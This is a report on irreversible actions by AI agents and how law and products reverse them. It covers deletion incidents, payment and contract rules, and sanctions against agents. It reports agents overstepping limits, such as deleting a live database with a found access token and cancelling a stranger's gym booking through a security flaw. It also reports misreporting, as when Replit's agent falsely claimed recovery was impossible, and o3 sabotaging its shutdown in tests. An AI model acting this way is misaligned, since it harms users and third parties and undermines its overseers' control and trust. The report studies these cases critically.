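Irreversible calls cluster in certain kinds of work, so real calls are not independent. Suppose the family's travel agent makes five calls: two searches, two bookings and an email. The flight booking and the email are irreversible. A coding agent makes another 245 calls, all reversible. Irreversible calls are then 0.8% of the total but 40% of the travel agent's calls. Anthropic sampled calls instead of whole tasks, so long coding jobs with many small edits weigh heavily in its average, as the researchers acknowledge. That average is a poor guide to agents that mostly book, pay or send messages.

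Anthropic could follow complete sessions in its own coding tool, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, and it advises governments against requiring approval of every action. This advice seems reasonable for code, which people can test before they release it. But interrupting an agent only prevents further actions, so this kind of supervision also needs a way to undo the actions already taken.

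### What tool providers declare

Trofimov and Novikov counted tools instead of calls. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026, when it listed 18,688 servers, the programs through which providers offer their tools. They asked each server that had an internet address, about half of the total, for its list of tools, without calling any of the tools. Of these servers, 4,838 replied, listing 98,291 tools in total.

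They then checked which tools had MCP's four optional hints about a tool's behaviour. One publisher published 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) and filled in all four hints on every one.

| Share of tools that | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| carry at least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| carry all four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| carry no hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| can change something and say whether the change is destructive | 12.9% | 11.7% |
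| declare a destructive operation | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The publisher seems to have used a template. One combination of hints (read-only, not destructive, safe to repeat, in contact with outside systems) appears on 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of tools from other publishers. A hint therefore doesn't show that anyone considered that particular tool.

The 3.1% figure is less sensitive to this publisher, but it counts declarations that nobody tested for accuracy. It also excludes tools without hints, which MCP clients are supposed to assume may be destructive. A client that follows this rule would have to treat at least 29% of the tools as possibly destructive (the 26.0% without any hint plus the 3.1%).

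The census counts each tool once, whether agents call it a million times or never, so comparing the 3.1% of tools with the 0.8% of actions does not show that agents mostly avoid dangerous tools. If an agent has 97 harmless tools and three that delete things, 3% of its tools are destructive however often it uses them. If it deletes something once in every 1,000 calls, 0.1% of its actions are destructive. If its job is to clear out old files and it alternates between listing and deleting them, the share is 50%.

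The labels "destructive" and "irreversible" also mean different things. A provider could mark an email tool as non-destructive, but Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and so do Waghmare and Sufi in their register of 536 tools. To relate a share of tools to a share of actions, someone would have to record how often agents call each tool and what happens when they do.

### Deleted databases and files

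In July 2025, an agent in the coding tool Replit deleted, without permission, a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a company for software entrepreneurs. The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Lemkin later wrote, in posts quoted by LatestLY, that this was wrong and the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, which may only mean that Lemkin had to start it himself.

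Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, also says in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that saved checkpoints made the recovery possible and that the agent had "hallucinated" that recovery was impossible. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up data he could still recover. Replit responded by making the agent search the product's documentation before answering such questions. It also began separating test databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, pointed out that Replit had a one-click restore for a whole project, according to The Stack. Such a button is more dependable than a better-informed agent because the user can find it without asking the agent that caused the damage.

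In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, and PocketOS could not see the backup it needed. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 on a task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system meant for testing. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it had found on the computer. It assumed the deletion would affect only the staging copy, but the volume held the live database. The backups PocketOS could see were on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest other copy was three months old.

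Accounts conflict on whether the data was recovered. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treats the three months of data as permanently lost, and Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover them. Both follow Crane's initial statements, which later first-hand statements contradict. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data again. Tom's Hardware reported Crane's announcement that Railway's chief executive had told him of the recovery. Full recovery is therefore better supported, although the claim that nothing is missing comes from Railway, which has an interest in making it.

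Railway could restore the data because it keeps off-site "disaster backups" for events such as a data-centre fire, whether or not customers have set up their own. PocketOS could not undo the deletion, but Railway could. Rating the call as irreversible would have been correct when the agent made it, even though PocketOS later got its data back.

Recovering the data did not undo all the harm. While the data was missing, Crane spent hours with customers, rebuilding their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, and the rental companies had to do emergency work by hand. Any booking taken after the deletion would be missing from the restored copy, so someone would have to merge the two sets of records.

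Before the incident, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Deletions requested by a program, as the agent's was, took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to requests from programs and also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab adds that the token gave access to the customer's entire account, although Railway offers narrower ones. The process for creating a token hadn't made the choice clear.

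This rescue doesn't cover every deletion on Railway. In a later thread on its support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a company asked for the same help after a command inside the database deleted its contents but left the volume in place. The reply described this as very different from the earlier case, because Railway's safeguard covers deletions of the volume itself. An agent with a database password can run the same kind of command.

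Backups also expire. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to its documentation. If an agent corrupts a few records and nobody notices for ten days, all the daily backups from before the error are gone. The customer would need a weekly or monthly backup, if it had scheduled any, and would have to work out which later changes to keep.

### An agent that owned up, and backups that half worked

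Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), reports a data loss in July 2026 that the agent disclosed to its user at once. A developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website, with permission to run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of a database's structure. The command uses a "shadow" database, which Prisma empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live database, so Prisma emptied that instead.

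Prisma wiped the data in all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It rebuilt the database structure from outdated files, so two tables missing from those files disappeared completely. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of the site. The only source for this account is one Reddit post, so the details are uncertain.

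The `migrate diff` command was destructive because of the address the agent supplied. A rule that sorts tool calls by command name would probably have let it through, because the name suggests a harmless comparison, and the agent missed the danger too. To catch it, a rule would have to check the arguments, as Atomix's adapters can, and identify the live database from its address. A database account that could read but not delete would have been a simpler protection.

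In November 2026, Claude reported a serious mistake more usefully than Replit's agent had, by directing its user to the remedy. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had asked it to correct page numbers in old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to a message saying that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and his class notes from 2023. It asked whether he could restore them from Dropbox, an online storage service that keeps copies of deleted files, and the files were recovered that way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

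In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 deleted files from a developer's system drive, probably because of a syntax error in a command. The developer restored about 98% of his data from his own daily backups. He had turned off the permission checks so that the agent could work for hours without him. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that an automatic permission mode would very likely have blocked the deletion. This account comes from Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»* ("This is madness"), a Russian news item based on the developer's posts, and no independent report confirms it.

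In all these cases, the recovered data came from a copy the agent had not destroyed, usually because another company or system held it. Railway's customer-facing backups did not offer this protection, because one request could delete them together with the original. An agent should therefore not have access to the backups that may be needed to undo its actions, though a handful of publicised incidents can't show how much this precaution would help.

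### The television season that an AI agent probably did not delete

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, five weeks before its premiere. Its anonymous sources claimed that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. Digital Trends repeated the story in *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* but noted that AI's role was disputed.

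The broadcaster, TV4, changed its account during the day. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first said that it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted on its own and blamed a failed backup. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff and no AI involvement. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) treats this finding as correcting the original report.

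TV4 is not a neutral investigator, but its account is on the record, while Aftonbladet's sources remain anonymous. The case therefore shouldn't count as a loss caused by an agent unless better evidence appears. It has still been included in lists of AI accidents. In November, Tom's Hardware mentioned it alongside PocketOS in an article about Baude's files, describing it as a show that an agent had "reportedly" deleted.

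Whoever deleted the edited season, the raw footage survived, so the editors can make the season again. TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027, and Aftonbladet put the lost work at several hundred days. Such a loss can in principle be repaired if the source material survives, but the repair takes about as much work as the original edit, so a backup of the footage alone is little help to a company whose product is the edit.

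### Effects that no backup reaches

Restoring a copy of the data only repairs damage that consists of missing data. Life.ru also reports that an agent whose user wanted a place in a class at an Australian gym found a security flaw in the booking system and cancelled a stranger's reservation to move its user up the queue. The agent then could not give the stranger the place back. This report is as weakly sourced as the one about the system drive, but it describes a kind of harm that most of the rollback systems ignore. The stranger was neither the agent's principal nor someone the agent was dealing with, and had no way to reverse the cancellation.

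Messages to outsiders are another example. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted invented information about an unsolved murder to a US police website during a test, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, which draws on a report by Anthropic. The Insider, also citing Anthropic, reports that the company's agents filed 20 false and incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website. Anthropic can withdraw an application or send the police a correction, but it can't give back any time officers spent on a false lead. Restoring the test environment would not retract the tip or the applications.

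Even less can be done to repair a disclosure. Digital Trends has reported that OpenAI revealed another data breach at the Australian government caused by one of its AI agents. When an agent opens a file it was not supposed to see, the original is unchanged, so a backup has nothing to restore. The company that runs the agent can delete its own copies, including those in the agent's working text and logs, but the file's owner has to trust that it has done so, and neither of them can recall a copy that has gone elsewhere. Running the agent in sealed hardware that provably deletes what it has read, as in Schlegel and Sun's design, would help, but only if the agent had been inside it from the start.

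Anthropic's figure of 0.8% may therefore understate irreversible harm. Reading a file changes nothing, so a rating model could easily class it as reversible. Whether it was a harmful disclosure depends on who owned the file and who could see the agent's output, which a single call may not show.

### What news reports leave out

Nobody knows how many deletions of this kind happen, so the incidents cannot be used to calculate a rate. They probably also misrepresent how often recovery works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents delete 1,000 databases in a year and owners restore 950. If one in ten owners with a lasting loss goes public, but only one in a hundred of the others does, readers hear of 5 losses and about 10 recoveries. Lasting losses would then make up a third of the known cases but only 5% of all cases.

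The distortion could also go the other way. A founder angry at a supplier has a reason to post about a failure, but a company that has lost its customers' records may prefer to say nothing. Small errors, such as a wrong price in a few hundred records, are less likely to make the news than an empty database, and may be harder to reverse because nobody looks for them in time.

Crane published his first post while he believed the data was lost, and articles that relied on it stayed online after Railway had restored the database. A list of incidents compiled from early reports would have counted PocketOS as a permanent loss and the television season as the work of an AI.

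These cases also cannot be used to rank the models. Claude appears in most of them, but this may reflect how many developers use it for coding and how readily journalists report on it. A comparison would require knowing how many tasks each model carried out with similar permissions. The companies that run the agents have some of this information, and Anthropic's study shows that a provider can publish counts without exposing individual customers. Data on how often customers used an undo function and how often it failed would be even more useful.

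### Undo as a product

Companies that host agents or sell tools for supervising them now offer ways to undo agents' actions. Replit's checkpoints, much like those in AgentRewind, save the state of a project so that the user can go back to it.

Rubrik, a data security company, released a "rewind" feature in August 2025 that can reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code in systems a business already uses. It takes snapshots of the systems that Rubrik's software monitors. Devvret Rishi, who runs the company's AI business, told IT Brew that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to undo, as are actions "outside of your four walls of control", which include the family's flight and email.

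Even within the systems that a rewind tool can restore, a buyer would want to know whether a rewind erases other people's later work. Restoring whole snapshots did this in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. In a sales database, it could erase every order that staff had entered since the agent's error.

Some consultants prefer to limit how much needs undoing. CJ Combs of Columbus, a consultancy, helped a cleaning company whose agent decides whether a job report is a new record or an update to an old one. A wrong choice may overwrite a correct record and affect what people are paid. Combs added a second agent that places new records in a temporary store and notifies an employee, who can reverse the change. This is a modest form of staging, and it works only if the second agent notices the problem or the employee checks.

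Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC would keep the language model from performing the critical step. The agent can plan and track the work, but an ordinary script makes the change, using fixed credentials and known steps. The script also writes an "undo file", which records the original state or the exact operation that would restore it. Someone can test the script and its undo file beforehand, which is an advantage over asking a model to work out the reversal, as GoEX and RAC sometimes do. This approach only works for tasks predictable enough to script.

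Railway's own assistant stages every destructive operation until the user has reviewed it, and a connection through its MCP server uses short-lived tokens for chosen projects instead of a permanent one stored on the computer. These protections cover the routes that Railway designed for agents. The PocketOS agent bypassed the protections that existed at the time by sending a request directly to an older interface, so the delay on deletions, which applies to every route, is probably the more important change.

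The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours. Crane noticed within minutes, and so would most companies whose customers suddenly couldn't see their bookings. A volume that nobody uses at weekends is less safe. If an agent deletes it at six on Friday evening, the period for undoing the deletion ends at six on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work.

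## How payment, trading and contract rules reverse or uphold automated transactions

Railway chose to let its customers undo a deletion within 48 hours. People who pay by card have had a similar right for decades, and in the United States it comes from a statute, so companies can't withdraw it. Exchanges and courts also decide which transactions stand, including trades that two computers made without anyone monitoring them.

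### Card disputes and bank errors

A US credit card holder can dispute a "billing error" by writing to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Billing errors include unauthorised charges, wrong amounts and goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard add their own rules for *chargebacks*. In a chargeback, the card holder's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest this with evidence such as a delivery record. If the challenge fails, the merchant loses the payment and often the goods.

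The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and electronic transfers. The customer again has 60 days from the statement to report an error, and the bank has ten business days to investigate, or usually 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. When a thief uses a lost or stolen card, a customer who reports the loss within two business days of discovering it pays at most 50 dollars. After that the limit rises to 500 dollars, and a customer who still hasn't reported the theft 60 days after the statement can lose everything the thief takes from then on. These limits and deadlines resemble the deductible and reporting deadline that might keep an agent's principal careful.

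Neither statute seems to help the family with its flight. The airline charged the correct amount and will fly them. The 1978 act also doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the card to the person who used it, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The family gave its agent the card. A lawyer could argue that an AI agent isn't a "person" under the act, but then the payment looks even more like the family's own. Nobody wrote these definitions with agents in mind, so a court might read them differently.

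### Payments that are final

Once the receiving bank has accepted a wire transfer, the sender can generally only ask for the money back. Payments on FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant payment service, are also final, and a blockchain transfer may not involve a bank that the sender could ask. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, a post on the blog fintechpov, ranks card payments and some bank debits as the most reversible, wires in the middle, and instant and blockchain payments last. The ranking is the blogger's judgement, but it matches these rules.

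In one of the blog's examples, an agent sends digital dollars to the right address on the wrong blockchain. The amount is normal, the address is on the approved list and a simulation of the transfer succeeds, but the recipient can't access the money. The suggested remedy is to send a tiny sum first and wait until the recipient confirms through another channel that it arrived. This precaution costs little for a payout, but it wouldn't help with the flight, because an agent can't buy a small part of a seat as a test.

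Companies already budget for fraud, but fintechpov argues that one agent's mistakes are harder to budget for because they tend to happen together. If 1,000 payments each have an independent 1% chance of going astray, the company loses about ten of them and can plan for that. If there is instead a 1% chance that a single wrong entry misdirects all 1,000, the average loss is the same, but the company will occasionally lose every payment at once. This second case is much more dangerous in a payment system without reversals.

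### Trades that exchanges cancel

Stock exchanges cancel some trades made at prices far from recent ones. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and some shares sold for a cent. The exchanges afterwards cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from those shortly before the crash, but did not reverse sales at 59% below. They later set narrower limits and published them in advance. A trader who wants a review normally has to ask within 30 minutes.

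Stock exchanges decide whether to cancel a trade based on its price, regardless of whether anybody intended it. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight had to keep the rest and lost more than $440 million.

A price test is quick, so the other side soon knows whether it can rely on the trade. But the test requires a market price for comparison. There is an approximate market price for a hotel room, but not for a contract to plan a family's holiday.

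### The DAO

A blockchain has no operator who can cancel a trade, but people still run it. The DAO, an investment fund that operated as a smart contract on Ethereum, raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, in spring 2016. In June someone exploited a programming error to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund. The contract paid out money before it updated the investor's balance, so the attacker's program could withdraw the same balance repeatedly.

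The fund's code made the attacker wait about four weeks before moving the ether any further, while Ethereum's users argued. On 20 July most of them switched to new software that transferred the ether to another contract, from which the investors could reclaim it. In the terms used for agents, the transfer was closer to compensation than to restoring a snapshot, because it did not rewind the ledger to June and erase everyone else's payments since then.

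Some users refused to switch because the fund's terms made its code the final authority, and the attacker had arguably done only what the code allowed. They also feared that people who had overruled one contract would do it again, perhaps under pressure from a government. They continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic. The attacker kept the ether on that ledger but not on the new one.

A smart contract binds its parties only while the people who run the ledger accept its results. Nobody would split a ledger to reverse a family's 300-euro escrow, but a contract that holds a large share of its users' money is less certain to be upheld.

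### Two algorithms and a price 250 times too high

In April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cancelled absurd trades, as US exchanges had in 2010. Unlike the US exchanges, Quoine had told its users that trades were irreversible. The resulting Singapore Court of Appeal decision, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), is now a leading case on contracts between machines.

Quoine ran the exchange and did about 98% of its market-making, the constant offers to buy and sell that keep a market going. Its trading program took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which stopped placing orders. Over the next six days the old orders ran out. The exchange's software then flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

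By then the best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. B2C2's software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. If it found too few, it used a fixed price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 bitcoin it would have received at the market price. Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and restored the balances.

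B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a page of risk warnings, posted on its website a month before the trades, where it said it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court held that Quoine had not given users enough notice to make the warning part of the contract. It also declined to read an unwritten right of cancellation into terms that contradicted it. A platform that wants to reverse machines' mistakes has to put that right into the contract beforehand.

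Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the two customers had never meant to pay such a price. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. The majority thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades. It also considered what B2C2 had known, in case that view was wrong.

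Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when the programs made them, so the judges looked at what the programmer, Maxime Boonen, a director of the firm, had known and intended. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept a price of 10 bitcoin, and whether he had set the price to exploit that. They considered the whole period from the writing of the program to the moment of the trades, so a programmer who discovers a mistake and lets the software keep profiting from it isn't protected. The judges upheld the trades because Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 from the unexpected, and he learned of the breakdown only afterwards.

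One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority considered the email too late to count, but Mance thought it showed that anyone would have recognised an error at once. He thought B2C2 should give up a windfall that it could return without harm to anyone.

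The majority's approach is hard to apply to a language model. It relied on B2C2's software being deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, so one could trace a price back to the person who had chosen it. An agent running on a language model may answer the same offer differently on different days. The company that trained the model knew nothing about the sale, and the principal may have written only one sentence of instructions. There may be nobody whose knowledge counts, so a mistaken buyer might never get relief. Mance's test doesn't depend on how the software works, so it seems better suited to such agents, although it makes deals less certain.

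Suppose a seller's language-model agent writes in its working notes that the buyer has probably misread the price, and then accepts the order. A court would have to decide whether those notes show what the seller knew, a question that could not arise with B2C2's software.

The trial judge found that Quoine had wrongly reversed the trades but refused to order it to return the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much that returning it would have caused substantial hardship. He left the amount of damages to be decided later.

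### Promises made by chatbots

What a machine tells a customer can also bind a company. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, involved a customer, Jake Moffatt, who asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week of buying the first, but Air Canada refused to pay.

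The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

The tribunal did not turn the chatbot's answer into a contract. It found *negligent misrepresentation*, which means that the airline had carelessly given false information and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Moffatt received the difference between the fares paid and the reduced ones, which the tribunal put at 650.88 Canadian dollars. (The two tickets add up to ten dollars more than the total it used, so the award seems slightly too low.)

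Air Canada also referred to its contract terms but never produced them, so the case doesn't show whether a clause disclaiming the chatbot's answers would have worked. Customers who use agents could also have trouble proving reasonable reliance, because a company might argue that an agent can read the linked page in a second and should have done so.

According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invented. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy a car back as too generous. In most legal systems, whether the dealer could do this would depend first on whether the customer had already accepted. If so, the dealer would need to show something like a mistake that the customer recognised, which is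 difficult when the price was reasonable.

### Agents that shop in their user's name

On 4 August 2026, a US federal appeals court lifted an order that had provisionally barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's site. The agent, part of Perplexity's Comet browser, logs into customers' Amazon accounts, compares products and places orders. Amazon had sued Perplexity, and a lower court issued the order in March. Before the appeals ruling, Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction* interpreted the order to mean that a merchant's ban overrides a user's permission.

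As Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) explains, the court found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the computer-access laws it invoked. Those laws concern access by a person, and the court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". It therefore treated the user as the one accessing Amazon's servers, partly because Comet's design passes the agent's instructions through the user's own device. A court might rule differently on an agent that connects to the shop directly from its provider's servers.

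The ruling is about who accessed Amazon's site. Amazon can still sue for breach of its terms of use, and the ruling doesn't settle whether a user must pay for something the agent bought by mistake. But if courts regard the agent as the user's tool, the user will find it harder to argue that somebody else made the purchase.

### Statutes for contracts between machines

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted in some form, already covers purchases by software. It calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent." Under Ohio's version, reproduced by Trellis, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The family therefore can't get out of a booking merely because nobody reviewed it.

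The act also lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent withdraw from the transaction if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. The person must report the mistake promptly on discovering it, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used them. Buyers and sellers can't contract out of this rule, so online shops have a good reason to show a confirmation page. The rule covers an error by "the individual", such as typing 5 instead of 1, so it doesn't seem to apply if the family's own agent makes the mistake. In that case, the family has to rely on the general law of mistake.

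The UN Commission on International Trade Law went further with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, which expressly covers software that isn't deterministic. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. A model law has no force until a country enacts it.

Its Article 7 covers *attribution*, which means deciding who is legally treated as having taken an automated action. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such actions, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The guide describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality. Attribution doesn't settle who pays in the end, so a user may still have a claim against the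 company that supplied the agent.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives the user a way to disown an action. The other party can't rely on it if two conditions hold:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The parties can agree otherwise, and platform rules that reverse erroneous trades remain in force.

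### When an agent buys the wrong thing

The table applies the two error rules to bookings that might go wrong for the family. These readings of the rules are untested, and other law, such as the law on fraud, may help in each case.

| What happens | US error rule | Article 8 of the Model Law |
|---|---|---|
| A parent types 5 rooms instead of 1, and the hotel's site allows no correction | The parent can withdraw if quick enough | Doesn't apply, because a person made the typing error |
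| The agent books a normally priced room in the wrong city | Doesn't apply, because the agent made the error | The booking stands, because the hotel had no reason to suspect anything |
| The agent books 40 rooms for four named guests | Doesn't apply | The hotel probably can't insist on the booking |
| A seller hides text on its page that makes the agent buy a dearer product | Doesn't apply | The seller can't insist on the sale, because it knew |

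Article 8 does not cover the family's overspending, just as it does not cover the wrong-city order. Neither the airline nor the hotel knew about the 1,500-euro limit, so neither could have noticed that the agent had exceeded it. The article covers mistakes that look strange to the other party, and a shopping agent's most common mistakes probably look like ordinary orders.

Article 8's first condition may also become harder to meet. As users learn that agents make mistakes, a seller could argue that a buyer should have expected one. Under UNCITRAL's guide, the test is what the user could have expected of the particular action, given the type of transaction and trade custom. On that reading, a buyer could know that agents sometimes err and still not expect one to book 40 hotel rooms. If a court instead decided that knowing agents err means expecting any error, Article 8 would rarely apply.

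Proof is also difficult, because Article 8 doesn't set out who has to prove what and, according to the guide, the output of AI systems can be hard to explain or trace. Businesses can settle some of this in their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, at the European Law Institute, together with UNCITRAL. The May 2026 draft covers only contracts between businesses, and the institute has not yet approved it.

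### Signed instructions

A hotel would have reason to suspect a mistake if it could see what the family had told its agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, offers a way to pass on such instructions. The principal signs a *mandate*, a digital document that others can check for tampering. If the principal is present, the mandate covers the exact basket and price. If the agent will shop alone, the principal signs instructions in advance, such as a price limit and a deadline. A further mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part in the payment.

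In a dispute, a signed basket is strong evidence that the principal approved the purchase and its price. Signed instructions are weaker evidence because they show only what the agent was allowed to do. A merchant that sold the agent something clearly outside those limits would struggle to claim ignorance, but the instructions don't settle how to apply vague terms, such as whether a hotel near the motorway is "quiet". A signature also identifies only a key, so showing whom the agent contracted for may require identity binding, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

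A mandate would not by itself have saved the family's trip, because the airline and the hotel would each have seen an order within the signed limit. Someone who sees both orders, such as the card-issuing bank, has to add them up. Card rules and contract law, rather than the mandates, still determine who bears the loss when an agent breaks its instructions.

### The right to override an AI system

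Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness, to design them so that a human overseer can disregard, override or reverse their output and stop the system safely. An amendment in force since July 2026 postpones these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

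An agent that books holidays would normally fall outside the high-risk categories. Where Article 14 applies, it concerns the system's output, not the effects of that output. For example, if a bank's system refuses a loan, an overseer can reverse the refusal a week later, but that won't recover the house if the applicant has already lost it to another buyer.

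## Who is bound when the agent cannot be punished

Courts and legislators have so far mostly treated an AI agent as somebody's tool and looked for a person or company to answer for what it does. That works for an airline with a chatbot, but it is less help to a family that rents a holiday flat online from an agent working for a stranger. The agent takes a 600-euro deposit, promises to send the keys and never sends them. The family then spends 300 euros more than planned on a last-minute hotel room. The stranger has given no name, and fining the agent would achieve nothing.

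### What a threat needs to work

A landlord who takes deposits for flats that don't exist risks a lawsuit or prison. This threat restrains him only if he is still the same identifiable person when the sanction arrives, has something to lose, knows about the sanction before he acts, and wants to avoid it. Companies also meet these conditions, although they have no bodies or feelings. They keep one legal identity, own property, and employ managers who know the law and suffer if the company is penalized.

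It isn't clear what counts as one AI agent. It could be the model's weights, one running copy, a single conversation, or a group of copies working on the same task. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates why this matters with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna never deters Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing only one deters neither. A sanction therefore has to fall on everything that shares the goal, and nobody can reliably tell from outside which copies of a model share it.

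If the operator runs 1,000 copies of the agent, a sanction against one leaves 999 at work. Deleting the copy that took the deposit may not matter to the agent if the others carry on with the same goal. Arbel and his co-authors cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. At least some models therefore act as if it matters whether other copies exist.

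The developer can also change the weights. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a developer who alters 1% of a sanctioned model's parameters and releases it under a new name with a clean record. No accepted standard determines when a changed model counts as a new one. Even if the weights stay the same, the copy that made the promise often stops running when its session ends, and a later copy with no record of the deposit can't learn from the penalty.

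*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls the missing element "identity friction". People can't easily replace their fingerprints or their friends, but an agent may be able to clone itself and get new credentials. This limits how much a bad reputation can hurt it. Suppose bad reviews would cost the stranger 5,000 euros in lost business, but a new identity costs 50 euros and customers trust newcomers. He will buy the new identity and lose only 50 euros.

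The agent also has nothing of its own to lose, so it can't put down a deposit that would give it a reason to be honest. Money in a wallet the agent controls usually belongs to its principal, so seizing it punishes the principal.

The agent may not know about the sanction either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that liability reaches the responsible person after the act, and that this person can't pass its effect on to the agent as fast as the agent works. A later sanction therefore has "no demonstrated effect" on the agent's next act. The agent learns of the sanction only if someone adds it to the agent's instructions or memory, or trains a later model on it. In each case, a person responds to the sanction by changing the agent.

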